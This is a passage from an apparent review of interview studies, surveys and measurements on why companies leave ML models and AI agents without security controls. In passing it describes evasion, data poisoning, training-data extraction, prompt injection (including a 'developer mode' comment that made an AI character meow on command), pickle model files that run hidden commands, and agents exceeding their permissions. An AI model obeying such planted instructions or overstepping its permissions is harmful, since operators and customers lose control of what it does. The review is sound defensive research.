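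Four participants passed responsibility for attacks on models to others, such as another team or the client. Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability. One, who worked on medical software, could not see what anyone would gain by fooling the model. But a participant from a cybersecurity company had seen plenty of cases in which criminals exploited gaps in AI systems or business processes for partly automated fraud. Such doubt is therefore more reasonable in some businesses than in others, and a retailer that processes card payments has little reason for it.

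### How isolation leads to missing controls

Mink and colleagues published the most detailed account in 2023, based on interviews with 21 ML practitioners. They recruited through Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers, and paid 89 dollars for a 90-minute interview. The advertisement did not mention security, to avoid attracting mainly people interested in it. The interviewers asked about training and current projects, then about security in general, and only then about attacks on models, to see whether anyone raised the subject unprompted. They then gave a definition and asked what obstacles a defence would face.

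Nearly half the participants had not heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place. One had tested a model for vulnerability to adversarial attacks, and one reported a team dedicated to the problem. Nobody monitored a model for attacks. Several free toolkits for testing models existed, but no participant knew of any.

How ML developers learn is part of the explanation. Participants mostly learned what a project, a compliance rule or a degree required, and these requirements rarely covered attacks on models. Company security courses covered topics such as passwords and phishing. Participants doubted that the clients and managers who often set project requirements knew about attacks on models either. So few people ask for controls against these attacks, and developers don't learn enough to suggest them. Colleagues could have taught participants about the attacks,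 since participants relied on them for advice about what to read and how to build things. But no participant reported seeing security staff at the talks and competitions that companies held for their data scientists.

The clearest example of isolation came from a data scientist and manager in banking, whose clients could query models trained on sensitive financial data. This participant was not very worried about attacks, because the security team would be the "first line of defense", but also called that team relatively isolated and had never worked on a project with it.

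The data scientist's trust was misplaced. An attacker with an ordinary client account could recover training data just by sending queries. The security team's tools would detect only a valid login, a permitted service and a correctly formed request. Stopping the attack requires a control in or around the model, such as differentially private training or less detailed answers. The security team won't know to ask for one unless somebody tells them that a model can leak its training data. The data scientist didn't raise the subject because they assumed the security team had it covered.

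Another participant made a similar mistake without mentioning a security team. Anyone who can query a model can try to craft misleading inputs, and the participant's company let outsiders query its models through a public interface. But the participant believed that an attacker would first have to get deep into the company's own systems.

ML staff's isolation from one another also blocks the screening of data for poison, which requires knowing both where the records came from and what a tampered record could do to the model. Several data scientists did not know how their data had reached them, and one data engineer knew little about what the models would need. Some participants assumed their data was safe because it was internal, without knowing whether anyone had protected it. At the retailer, a data engineer might know that one batch of payments came from a new partner, and a data scientist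 might know that wrongly labelled payments can teach the classifier to accept fraud, but neither has a reason to inspect that batch unless they talk.

Even a developer who understands an attack may think that the defence is someone else's job. Participants named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT staff and the owner of the company, and one said that nobody was responsible. Participants often chose these people without considering whether they knew anything about attacks on models. A web developer can repair a faulty login page but probably can't make a classifier resist evasion, so nobody tests the model. A few participants took the initiative. One removed private information from a dataset without being asked, but a control like that lasts only as long as the person stays on the project.

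Tight deadlines can keep a team from adding a control that everybody supports. One engineer said project schedules were so short that there was "no time nor energy" for defences. Another pointed out that it takes time just to understand the attacks. A defence contractor thought adequate protection would need three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. A security team with ready-made tools could reduce the time and money needed, but better communication would not remove the need for either.

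A team may also oppose a control because it reduces accuracy. One participant, who built economic forecasts, said that a bank would not want to lose money through less accurate predictions and that the security staff should adapt, "not the modelers". Another thought that customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could otherwise ruin the project. The retailer faces the same choice if a hardened fraud classifier would block more genuine payments. Leaving the control out may be the right decision, provided that someone has compared the sales it would lose with the fraud it would prevent. The ML team can estimate the lost sales, but the fraud investigators know more about the fraud, so the retailer may make the wrong choice if the two groups never talk.

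Some teams came close to having a security control without meaning to. One participant offered colleagues a treat if they could break a new model with any input they liked, which resembles adversarial testing. Another compared recent data with data from a month earlier to see whether it had changed, which could reveal some kinds of poisoning. But such tests mostly looked for innocent errors, such as those caused by negative numbers or unusual formats, and a clever attacker would try other things. A security engineer could perhaps have turned either habit into a real control with little effort. This is the study's strongest argument for bringing developers and security engineers together, because the developers were already doing much of the work.

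The defence contractor was the only participant whose assigned work explicitly covered attacks on models, and the only one with colleagues who were experts in both security and machine learning. The contractor's team also saw such attacks constantly. The team may have taken the attacks seriously because its experts worked together, or it may have hired the experts because attacks were frequent, but one case isn't enough to tell which.

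Much of what the participants said about obstacles was also hypothetical. Nearly half of them learned about these attacks during the interview, and only one had ever installed a defence, so most had never had to weigh a defence against a deadline or a loss of accuracy. Their comments on isolation and responsibility are firmer evidence because they describe how the participants already worked.

### What changed with language models

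Language models let people build agents without working for a company. In *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 independent developers of AI agents in China, most of whom responded to posts on Rednote and WeChat. The team excluded people who built their agents for companies or start-ups. Only one participant had a background in security or privacy, and none had a security team to consult.

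Only one developer raised prompt injection without being asked, and compared it with attacks on databases, a comparison that David C warns against. Eleven did not know about risks such as evasion even when asked. Eight recognised that users could attack an agent with crafted prompts. One of them described a user who posted a comment that contained the words "developer mode" and told an AI character that it was a cat and should meow 100 times. The character started meowing at once. In general, though, the developers worried more about false or harmful output, which they treated as a security problem.

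Ten participants placed responsibility for security on others, such as the platforms and model suppliers they used, and nine put security off until their product grew or faced a concrete threat. Six left out controls on their own servers because they assumed reputable services were secure by default. The security analysts in the 2020 study had trusted ML libraries for much the same reason.

Accidental controls turned up here too. Ten developers made their agents follow fixed workflows to get reliable behaviour from models that sometimes make things up. Such workflows resemble the designs that limit what planted text can make an agent do, so they may offer some protection against prompt injection, depending on how much freedom they leave the model.

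These developers lack many of the same protections as the practitioners in the older studies, but the usual explanation, failed communication with a security team, cannot account for this because they have no such team. The missing controls might have more to do with knowledge, time and a habit of trusting large suppliers. These developers could also be an extreme case of isolation, with no security engineer to correct their mistakes. One participant had learned how to counter prompt injection in company training, which supports the second explanation. But Zhang and colleagues did not interview a comparable group of company developers, so their study cannot show how much difference a security team would make.

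Some security staff have learned a good deal about attacks on language models. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security operations staff at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. They included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. The interviews were about using language models in security work, and the researchers deliberately left prompt injection and data poisoning off their list of risks to discuss. Many participants raised these attacks anyway. One warned that prompt injection still had no reliable defence. Another had found a badly configured AI assistant that exposed all employees' salaries.

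Many participants, including an engineer who used language models every day, admitted that they did not understand what the models can do. One participant considered publicly accessible models a high risk and private ones a lower risk, although planted text can reach a private assistant too. Another asked for written procedures for responding to attacks on language models, which suggests that knowing about attacks had not yet led to a plan for handling them.

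The participants probably know more than most of their peers elsewhere, because the researchers accepted only people with experience of language models and turned away three who had none. The participants were also describing tools they used themselves. A security engineer can understand prompt injection in their own team's assistant and still be unaware that developers on another team have given an agent access to refunds.

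A control can also go missing because testing starts late. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming (attacking AI systems to test them) or were closely involved in it. Much of this work concerned harmful content, so only part of the evidence is about security. Eleven participants said that testing began only after developers had built the software, when changes are expensive, and four said that it sometimes came just before release.

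In one case, testers of a weather-forecasting system paused the sensors connected to it. Their managers were furious and ordered them to stop. The team defending the system could not fix the flaw because it was part of the system's basic design. In another case, a tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the testers should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

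In this case, the testers told their managers about the weakness, but the managers did not want to know. The testers needed a manager willing to delay the release, so more meetings with developers would not have helped much. Most participants were young, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. Their managers might have described the same events differently, perhaps as a decision to fix other problems first.

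One participant told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults where the developers expect them, and so become less creative. The retailer might therefore want to have its security engineers work closely with the agent's developers to design the refund check, but have someone from outside attack it.

### What the interviews can establish

The studies differ in whom they heard and in how their samples might mislead.

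| Study | People interviewed | Were security staff heard? | Main weakness of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | A developer and a security colleague at each of 28 organisations | Yes | No start-ups, and many cybersecurity companies |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 practitioners at start-ups | Not as a separate group | Large companies declined to take part |
| Mink and colleagues | 21 ML practitioners | No | Young people from a freelancing website |
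| Zhang and colleagues | 28 independent agent developers | No, they had none | Volunteers from Chinese social networks |
| Thurner and colleagues | 25 security operations staff | Only security staff | All had experience of language models |
| Ren and colleagues | 17 people involved in AI red teaming | Mainly testers | Mostly young, and often testing for harmful content |

The interview with the data scientist in banking shows that an ML team can rely on a security team it has never worked with, but the interviews cannot show how often this happens. Even if 13 percent of all ML practitioners monitored their models for attacks, there would be a 5 percent chance that nobody in a random sample of 21, the size of the study by Mink and colleagues, did so (0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05). The study's sample was not random, so the real uncertainty is greater, and Mink and colleagues warn against generalising from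 it.

Although the participants were recruited through a freelancing website, only three of the 21 described themselves as freelancers, contractors or self-employed, and 12 had full-time jobs. This makes it less of a concern that they were unusually cut off from their employers' security teams. Their age may matter more, because the average participant was 27, and a junior data scientist may not know about arrangements that senior colleagues have made with the security team.

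The one-sided samples are a more serious weakness. When an ML developer says that nobody protects the model, it shows only that the developer knows of no protection. The security team may have limited or logged queries to the model without telling the developers. The more isolated the teams are, the less each knows about what the other has done. Interviews are therefore better evidence of isolation than of the missing controls it is said to cause. Confirming that a control is missing requires inspecting the system. Interviewing only one side also makes it easy to blame the other, since few people volunteer that they ignored the other team's messages.

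Developers often gave the lack of known attacks as a reason for not acting. One participant in the study by Bieringer and colleagues was not concerned about poisoning because the company had not seen much of it in the images that users uploaded. That observation is much weaker evidence if the company does not monitor its models for attacks, and the participants in the study by Mink and colleagues did not. The developers may be right that such attacks are rare, but they can't establish that from their own experience.

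Kakkad and colleagues ran a ten-minute online survey of industry professionals, though they describe it as interviews. Such a survey can link people's backgrounds to their concerns, but it gives researchers little chance to ask why a control was never built. Surveys of whole organisations can show how common unclear responsibility is, which interviews cannot.

### The same disconnect in ordinary software

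Unclear responsibility may have little to do with machine learning. *It's not my responsibility to write them* (Naji, Reichmann and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 people in product management, who decide what software should do and which features come first. Participants spent an hour online writing requirements for a product and answering a questionnaire.

Security was not the participants' top priority, but they were aware of it. Only 10 percent wrote no security requirements, and only 4 percent identified no security risks. Most saw security requirements as a responsibility shared with security experts, software architects and developers, but they had no clear process for dividing the work. Fifty-four percent believed that security would be addressed even if the requirements did not mention it.

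The data scientist in banking made much the same assumption about the security team. Mink and colleagues note that earlier studies of ordinary software also found developers leaving security to other teams. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of app developers had access to a security expert, although involving one was associated with more frequent security updates.

Software developers and ML developers differ most clearly in what they know about security. According to Mink and colleagues, many software developers in earlier research knew about common vulnerabilities and how to fix them, whereas most of their own participants did not understand at least one basic idea about attacks on models. The comparison with the product managers is less exact, because writing a security requirement takes far less work than building a control. Still, it suggests that a company could train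 its ML developers thoroughly in evasion and poisoning and end up with the same problem as ordinary software, where people know the risks but expect someone else to deal with them.

That expectation may do more harm in machine learning. If a product manager forgets to ask for protection against SQL injection, the application may still be protected, because many web frameworks use parameterised queries by default and a routine security scan may catch the remaining flaws. ML developers have fewer such protections. Many participants in Mink and colleagues' study said they would look for a defence already built into their usual libraries or cloud platform, but none of them knew of one. If the retailer's developer forgets to ask for a limit on refunds, no library will add it, because only the retailer knows which refunds it is willing to pay.

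## Surveys of organisations

Surveys of hundreds of people provide estimates of how often controls are missing and how often nobody is clearly responsible for them. Most of the recent surveys come from businesses that sell security products, training or advice, and most respondents volunteered. Academic researchers have less commercial interest in the results, but their surveys are smaller, and the best known predate language-model agents.

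### Which assets have controls, and who decides

In July 2026 the SANS Institute (2026), which trains security staff, asked the security community to answer a new survey. SANS said that existing surveys covered adoption, incidents and policies, but not which AI assets companies were protecting or who made those decisions. Over 300 security professionals responded. Lenny Zeltser of SANS and Sounil Yu, who designed the survey, published the results in September as the AI Security Decisions Report.

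*My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) reports that respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had. Security features from AI and cloud providers ranked second, controls built in-house third, and products made specifically for AI security last. This order fits the published catalogues, in which most recommended controls are familiar.

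Three assets that make agents work were the least likely to have dedicated controls, which Zeltser defines as controls set up for that asset in particular. The first is the orchestration layer, which at the retailer is the software that connects the language model to the order and refund systems. The second is runtime data, meaning the prompts, retrieved text and memory that pass through the agent. The third is the agent's identity, meaning the credentials it uses to look up orders and issue refunds.

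Respondents also named runtime data and agent identities most often when asked what worried them, so ignorance among security staff is unlikely to be the main reason these assets lack controls, at least in this group. Almost nobody worried about AI-generated code, although it was the most common AI asset and fewer than half of the organisations that had it had a dedicated control for it. Respondents may have thought their ordinary code scanners were enough. A missing dedicated control can therefore mean either that an asset is unprotected or that a general tool already covers it.

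The CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions in fewer than half of the organisations. One respondent in eight said several leaders shared accountability and none was primarily accountable. Another one in eight said their organisation had not yet decided who was accountable.

### Why the link between ownership and controls does not show cause

Respondents whose organisations had not settled who was accountable were about twice as likely as those whose CISO was accountable to report no dedicated control for any AI asset. This is the survey's most relevant finding on the organisational gap. It is consistent with controls going missing when nobody owns them, but it could also appear if ownership made no difference.

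Suppose that companies which have only just started using AI tend not to have appointed an owner or set up dedicated controls yet. In the invented figures below, 40 percent of these companies have no dedicated controls, compared with 10 percent of companies that use AI widely, regardless of who is accountable.

| | No settled accountability | CISO accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Just starting to use AI | 12 of 30 have no dedicated control | 12 of 30 have no dedicated control |
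| Using AI widely | 1 of 10 | 10 of 100 |
| All companies | 13 of 40, or 33% | 22 of 130, or 17% |

The bottom row shows a twofold difference, even though naming an owner has no effect in either kind of company. Comparing companies with similar AI use would remove this particular problem. Zeltser's own interpretation allows for the problem, since he thinks many organisations without settled accountability have not yet deliberately decided how to secure AI.

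Adopting controls could also lead a company to name an owner for AI security, because if it buys a tool to monitor its agents, someone has to run it. Or the answers may reflect what respondents know, since an engineer who doesn't know who is accountable for AI security may not know about the controls either.

The group is also small, at about 40 people (one in eight of some 300). With the invented figures above, even a random sample would be consistent with a true ratio anywhere from about 1.1 to 3.5. The real sample was not random, because respondents chose to answer a public appeal. Someone frustrated that nobody is responsible for AI security may be especially keen to fill in a survey about it, and may also judge the company's controls harshly.

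### How wording and respondents change the figures

Several other surveys from 2026 covered similar topics. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports answers from 536 security and IT practitioners and a separate group of 57 senior security leaders. The security vendor Backslash sponsored the survey. *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (IANS, 2026) draws on a survey of 113 CISOs. IANS sells research and advice to CISOs. The security vendor Check Point published a report on the largest survey, of 1,042 security and IT professionals, and the technology news site TechInformed summarised the report.

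| Survey | Interest behind it | A figure on controls | A figure on ownership or governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeltser, over 300 security professionals | The designers also promote their own framework for choosing AI defences | Agent assets are the least likely to have dedicated controls | The CISO is accountable in fewer than half of organisations |
| Bromiley, 536 practitioners and 57 leaders | A vendor sponsored it; SANS sells training | 30% of practitioners report AI security assessments and penetration tests | 36% of practitioners and 50% of leaders report a formal AI risk programme |
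| IANS, 113 CISOs | IANS sells advice to CISOs | 71% have done no adversarial testing | 66% have a separate AI policy |
| Check Point, 1,042 professionals, in TechInformed | Check Point sells security products | 56% have no formal testing of generative AI applications, or test only ad hoc | 44% name the CISO or security team as accountable |

The figures on testing are not comparable. If the retailer had once hired a contractor to attack its customer-service agent but did no regular testing, IANS would count it among the 29 percent that have done adversarial testing, and Check Point among the 56 percent whose testing is missing or ad hoc. *AI Security Priorities* cites a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which 37 percent of organisations said they had processes to check the security of AI tools before deployment. The retailer would have to answer no to that question, unless it also checked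 the tools it bought.

IANS describes the same survey figure in two ways. Its article says that 71 percent of organisations "have not yet conducted adversarial testing", while its promotional page for the same data, *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*, says that 71 percent have not tested their AI systems "at all". The second claim is much broader, because a data science team that checks its model for errors on unusual inputs has tested it, although not against an attacker. IANS also reports that 16 percent of organisations use AI-specific red teaming and adversarial testing, well below the 29 percent left by the article's figure. Perhaps the 16 percent test as a standing practice and the rest of the 29 percent have tested only once.

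Results also depend on how many answers a survey allows. In Check Point's survey, 44 percent named the CISO or security team as primarily accountable for AI security risk, 40 percent a cross-functional committee, and 36 percent the chief information officer or IT leadership. These shares total 120 percent, so respondents could choose more than one answer. A survey that allows only one will find fewer shared arrangements. Unclear ownership looks common in both Zeltser's survey and Check Point's, but their results cannot be combined into one estimate.

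Bromiley interprets the difference between leaders and practitioners as a difference in perception, because both groups answered the same question. Half of leaders reported a programme, compared with only 36 percent of practitioners. This would be good evidence of poor communication if both groups worked at the same companies, but the leaders were a separate sample and were not matched with practitioners at their own companies. They may work at companies with more formal programmes. The sample of leaders was also small. Half of 57 is not a whole number, so at least one leader must have skipped the question, and even with all 57 the margin of error on the 14-point difference would be about 14 points.

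There is a similar problem with Bromiley's remark that some leaders reported both a formal programme and a policy still in its early stages. Fifty percent reported a formal programme and 44 percent an early-stage policy. These add up to 94 percent, so the two groups need not overlap. The practitioners' answers to the same question add up to about 100 percent, which suggests that each person could choose only one answer.

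SANS asked practitioners similar questions a year apart. The share of security teams with some role in governing their company's AI rose from 68 to 76 percent, while the share of organisations with a formal risk programme went from 35 to 36 percent. Security staff thus gained responsibility with few new formal processes for exercising it. One respondent said the job was to "draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore", a problem that better communication with developers would not solve.

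Bromiley also comes closest to measuring contact between AI developers and security engineers. Twenty-six percent of practitioners said that working with IT and data teams on secure deployment was part of their role in AI governance. The four most common activities add up to only 91 percent, so respondents may have had to choose one main activity, in which case many more than 26 percent may do such work.

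IANS found that organisations were much more likely to have AI policies than technical controls. Sixty-six percent had a separate AI policy and 60 percent kept a register of approved AI tools, but only 31 percent logged and monitored prompts, 19 percent had defences against prompt injection, and 15 percent filtered outputs. Only 14 percent included accounts used by software in access reviews. Check Point similarly found that 45 percent of organisations had documented AI security policies, but only 14 percent actively enforced and audited them.

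Vendors have an interest in alarming figures, but surveys with different sponsors find the same pattern of written policies and few working controls. The cause is less clear. IANS says that companies deployed AI first and left security teams to catch up, so the gap may narrow somewhat over time. However, 37 percent of the CISOs it surveyed said that adversarial testing was not currently a priority, which suggests a decision rather than a misunderstanding. IANS surveyed only CISOs, so its figures may miss tests that ML developers ran without telling them.

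### What academic surveys found

For *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Boenisch, Battis and colleagues surveyed ML practitioners online about attacks, defences and privacy law. They first ran a pilot with 41 practitioners from AI-related companies and 32 students, and used its free-text answers to write the main questionnaire. One later paper puts the main sample at 83 participants and another puts it at 72.

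Awareness of security and privacy threats was fairly low. Practitioners who had worked with ML for longer knew more, but those with higher degrees did not. This fits the interview evidence that developers learn about security mainly when their work requires it. The finding about degrees does not show that teaching fails, because a doctorate in machine learning may include nothing about attacks. The questionnaire explained each attack beside its name, so that people who knew the attack but not the name could say so. The explanations may also have led some to claim knowledge they had just acquired.

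A year later, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people, mostly ML engineers, researchers and data scientists. Eighty-two percent said they knew about machine learning, 35 percent about security, and 29 percent about attacks on models. The sample probably overrepresents this last group, because the team recruited partly in online communities, including one for a tool that tests models against attacks. Nine other people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little or found the subject irrelevant.

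To check whether participants were answering carefully, the survey included a made-up threat, a pattern in the training data that deletes the model after training. Participants rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it. Respondents in other surveys also rate threats from a list, but those surveys rarely include such a check.

Organisations reported more protective measures if they had experienced someone getting around an AI system, if they expected an attack, or if they had used models in production for longer. Their size made no clear difference. The link with time in production suggests that the invented example of companies new to AI is realistic, since experience with AI can explain some differences in controls. The measures were broad, such as documentation and incident response plans, so the result is only limited evidence about defences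 against evasion or poisoning.

### A survey of twelve professionals

Kakkad and colleagues reported a link between a background in security and concern about attacks on models. This is the most direct claim about how the two professions differ. They recruited their twelve participants at a conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni network, and paid each five dollars.

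With these twelve people they ran six tests, one each for work experience and education in security, machine learning and privacy. They counted a result as significant if it fell below 0.05. If no real links existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would still be

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26, or 26 percent.

Kakkad and colleagues did not correct their significance threshold for the number of tests. A common correction divides the threshold by that number, which gives about 0.008. Their results also have a more serious problem.

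They used Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. It considers every way the answers could have been distributed among the groups, then adds up the probabilities of all outcomes that are no more likely than the observed one. The published figures give only the probability of the observed outcome. For example, of the seven participants with an education in security, one called security "extremely relevant" to machine learning and six called it "moderately relevant". Of the other five, three answered "extremely relevant", one answered "moderately relevant", and one gave a weaker answer. The probability of exactly this outcome is 140/3,960, or 0.035, which is the published figure. Including the three less likely outcomes raises the total to 285/3,960, or 0.07.

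| Background | Published figure | Correct result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience in security | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Work experience in machine learning | 0.101 | 1.00 |
| Work experience in privacy | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Education in security | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Education in machine learning | 0.056 | 0.07 |
| Education in privacy | 0.001 | 0.73 |

None of the six correct p-values is below 0.05, even before correcting for multiple tests. The 0.001 reported for privacy education is also an arithmetic error, since the formula printed beside it gives 0.18.

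The answers also give no support to the claim that security staff worry more about attacks on models than ML developers do. Only one of the seven people with a security education chose "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without. Three of the four people counted as having an education in machine learning chose it, compared with one of the other eight. The question was also about how relevant security is to machine learning, which differs from how worried people are about attacks. The paper refers to another question, on whether machine learning is "essential", but the answers in its tables do not match that question.

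The survey's written answers are more useful. Some participants recommended hiring security experts or training ML engineers, and one suggested that ML and security teams run attack exercises together. These suggestions are reasonable, but twelve people's opinions cannot show how well they would work.

### Whether neglecting attacks on models is rational

A company may leave out a control because it expects few attacks. Security teams have more work than time, and a team that protects a model from poisoning while its staff reuse passwords probably has the wrong priorities. A missing control can therefore reflect good judgement, and developers and security engineers might agree to leave it out.

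The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues offers the best evidence for this view. Twenty-four of the 139 participants, or 17 percent, said that someone had got around one of their AI systems. The team then asked what had happened, and only five people (3.6 percent) described an attack on a model:

- Three described evasion. One involved job seekers who sent spam to improve their results in a hiring system. The other two involved image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and those participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.
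- Two described poisoning. In one case, a partner company's employees were labelling training data, feared that automation would replace them, and stalled or sabotaged the work.

Other participants described data breaches, hijacked computing power and other ordinary attacks, or gave too little detail to classify. One participant wrote that traditional attacks "still seem to be most prevalent" in AI.

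Many participants also had specific reasons to think an attack on their model was unlikely. Fourteen said that outsiders could not reach their training data. One trained models on data from clinical studies its company ran. Others could not see why anyone would attack their models. Some of these reasons may be good ones. Researchers have also criticised the attacks studied in academic papers as impractical. In response, *Towards More Practical Threat Models* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared the six most studied attacks with how 271 practitioners used AI.

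Some invented figures show how the argument works. Suppose the retailer has a 20 percent chance each year of an ordinary intrusion and a 1 percent chance of a successful attack on a model, and that either would cost it two million dollars. It can spend 50,000 dollars to halve one of these risks:

- Halving the risk of an intrusion saves 0.20 × 0.5 × $2,000,000 = $200,000 a year on average.
- Halving the risk of an attack on a model saves 0.01 × 0.5 × $2,000,000 = $10,000 a year on average.

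The retailer should spend the money on ordinary security, and the second control would not be worth buying even with money left over.

The usual reply is that companies do not count attacks they do not detect. If the retailer bases its 1 percent estimate on detected attacks, and it detects only one in ten, the true risk is 10 percent. Halving that risk would save 100,000 dollars a year, twice what the control costs. Ordinary security would still come first, but both controls would be worth buying.

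Companies probably miss attacks. In the IANS survey, only 31 percent of organisations logged and monitored prompts, so many of the others would have no record of a prompt injection. In Check Point's survey, 24 percent suspected an AI-related incident but lacked the data to confirm it. Grosse and colleagues concluded that attacks on AI models were less common than other attacks, but still suggested that companies might benefit from monitoring their models.

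The survey's count may be too low, but nobody knows by how much, because nobody knows what share of attacks companies notice. Readers of the same survey can reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they assume that companies notice one attack in ten or nine in ten. Settling the question would require monitoring a large number of systems and counting the attacks.

Newer surveys report far more attacks, but they define them loosely. In Bromiley's survey, 42 percent of practitioners ticked "adversarial attacks on AI models" on a list of attacks they had observed or experienced. The list was headed "AI-enabled" attacks, so some may have been thinking of attackers who use AI. All but one of the named techniques scored between 39 and 45 percent, which could mean that attackers use the techniques about equally, as Bromiley believes, or that respondents ticked most of the options they saw.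 When Grosse and colleagues asked for descriptions, only five of 24 reported cases were attacks on a model. If the same proportion applied to the 42 percent, the true figure would be about 9 percent. This is a rough guess because the two surveys asked different people four years apart.

The other large figures have similar problems. Fifty-four percent of organisations in Check Point's survey had confirmed an AI-related incident, but the types they reported included staff using unapproved AI tools (41 percent), attackers using AI-generated content such as phishing messages (37 percent), and sensitive data leaking to or through AI services (32 percent). A Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by the security vendor Zenity, also described by TechInformed, found that 47 percent of organisations had had a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. Fifty-three percent said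 an agent had exceeded its intended permissions, which can happen without an attacker.

The case for neglecting a control also depends on the control. It is strongest for adversarial training, which takes a lot of resources and protects against little besides evasion. It is weak for a rule that refunds go only to the original card, because that rule also prevents wrong refunds caused by dishonest employees and ordinary software errors. Logging the agent's actions also takes few resources, and without logs the retailer can't find out whether it was right to expect few attacks. The 2022 survey is a particularly poor guide for agents because it covered poisoning, evasion, model theft and leaks of training data, but not prompt injection.

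The link that Grosse and colleagues found between experience of attacks and protective measures is consistent with both positions. Companies may respond sensibly to the attacks they suffer, or those with better protection may notice more attacks.

### How experts ranked the priorities

If companies cannot judge the risks well from their own experience, expert opinion might help. *AI Security Priorities*, by RAND, the security company Irregular and others, ranks 68 possible projects. The team invited 30 experts to preliminary interviews, spoke to five of them, and compiled a list of 60 projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated how much work each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts they could find in public sources.

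The team then converted the five possible scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to reflect the wording of the scoring guide, so one 5 counts as much as ten 4s. With 14 experts, changing a single 4 to a 5 raises a project's average by 90/14, or about 6.4 points. The top four projects were a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage (46.9), sharing intelligence with AI developers (46.8), permission frameworks for agents (46.0) and confidential computing (42.7). Only 4.2 points separated first from fourth, so one expert's change of mind could have moved the fourth project to first place, which makes the broad grouping more reliable than the exact order.

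The team calculated cost-effectiveness as

average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1)).

The "+ 1" stands for the new project, which the formula assumes would contribute an equal share of the progress. A crowded field therefore scores badly even if the work in it is poor, and secret work inside companies does not count. Permission frameworks for agents, which are directly relevant to the retailer's refund tool, came third in importance but scored only 0.03 for cost-effectiveness. A shared hub of guidance and training materials had the highest cost-effectiveness score, 2.29, with an importance of only 8.8, which would have been 10 if every expert had given the hub a 4.

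Two of the authors who work for Irregular co-founded it and own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped to design the interviews and the workshop. Two of the three projects with the highest cost-effectiveness were protocols for auditing AI companies and specifications for expert attack testing, and Irregular sells both kinds of service. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for overseeing agents, and the paper also recommends developing such tools. The invited experts gave the scores, so these interests could not have determined the result alone, but they could have influenced which projects went on the list, how the team described them and whom it invited.

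The ranking provides little evidence about whether a gap between ML developers and security engineers is an important cause of missing controls. The guidance hub and a standard vocabulary for AI security, which also made the cost-effectiveness list, would address missing knowledge and misunderstandings. But none of the top projects on either list concerns how a company should divide security work between its teams. The section on agents that attack their own hosts recommends that experts in both fields work together, because either group alone may produce an incomplete account of the threats, but this recommendation did not come from the scoring. The experts were also thinking mainly about the most advanced AI developers and the governments that might protect them, so a ranking for retailers might be quite different.

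## Measurements of public code, model files and exposed servers

Interviews and surveys depend on what people know and are willing to tell. Researchers can avoid this limitation by inspecting model files on public download sites, the source code of open-source applications, and servers exposed to the internet. An inspection can establish that a particular file or server lacks a control, but it seldom reveals who left the control out or why.

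### Model files that run code

Most ML developers work in Python, whose built-in format for saving objects is pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object, and an instruction can call almost any function by name. An attacker can therefore hide an operating-system command in the file that runs when the file is loaded (Kellas, Li and colleagues, *PickleBall*, 2025). Security researchers have warned about this since 2011.

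Developers can protect themselves by using a format that has no room for code. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models, released one called Safetensors in September 2022. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) describes a Safetensors file as a header that lists the names and types of the model's weights, followed by numbers. The file leaves out the model's structure, so the developer has to get that elsewhere.

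The other option is to keep pickle but restrict the loader. The ML library PyTorch has a loader that allows only a short list of functions and rejects any file that uses others.

Kellas and colleagues counted file formats in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, at ten points over about two years. In March 2025, 44.9 percent of these 16,661 repositories contained a pickle file, and 21 percent contained models only in that format. The pickle-only repositories had more than 400 million downloads a month, and the number was rising. Repositories that offered both pickle and Safetensors had another 1.7 billion, but the download counts don't show which file people loaded.

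Hugging Face also has a tool that converts a model to Safetensors and sends the owner a proposed change. Casey and colleagues examined about 43,600 of these proposals and found that most developers had ignored them. Anyone can request a conversion of any public model, so many owners may have received a proposal they never asked for, about a model they no longer maintained. The lack of response therefore may not mean that developers were indifferent to security.

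PyTorch's restricted loader is an example of a secure default, a protective setting that is on unless someone turns it off. When it was introduced in version 1.13, the loader protected only developers who knew about the danger and remembered to turn it on. It has been on by default since version 2.6, so data scientists who have never heard of pickle attacks now get the protection without security training or help from a security team.

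The default restriction does not protect every user. Kellas and colleagues found that 219 of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories (15.4 percent) had a model that the restricted loader would refuse. Some library maintainers switch the restriction off so that their users' models keep loading. Anyone who loads a model through one of these libraries loses the protection without choosing to. Kellas and colleagues built a loader that works out separate rules for each library. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models but loaded only 79.8 percent of the 252 harmless ones, so it would still frustrate some users.

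### Settings labelled safe

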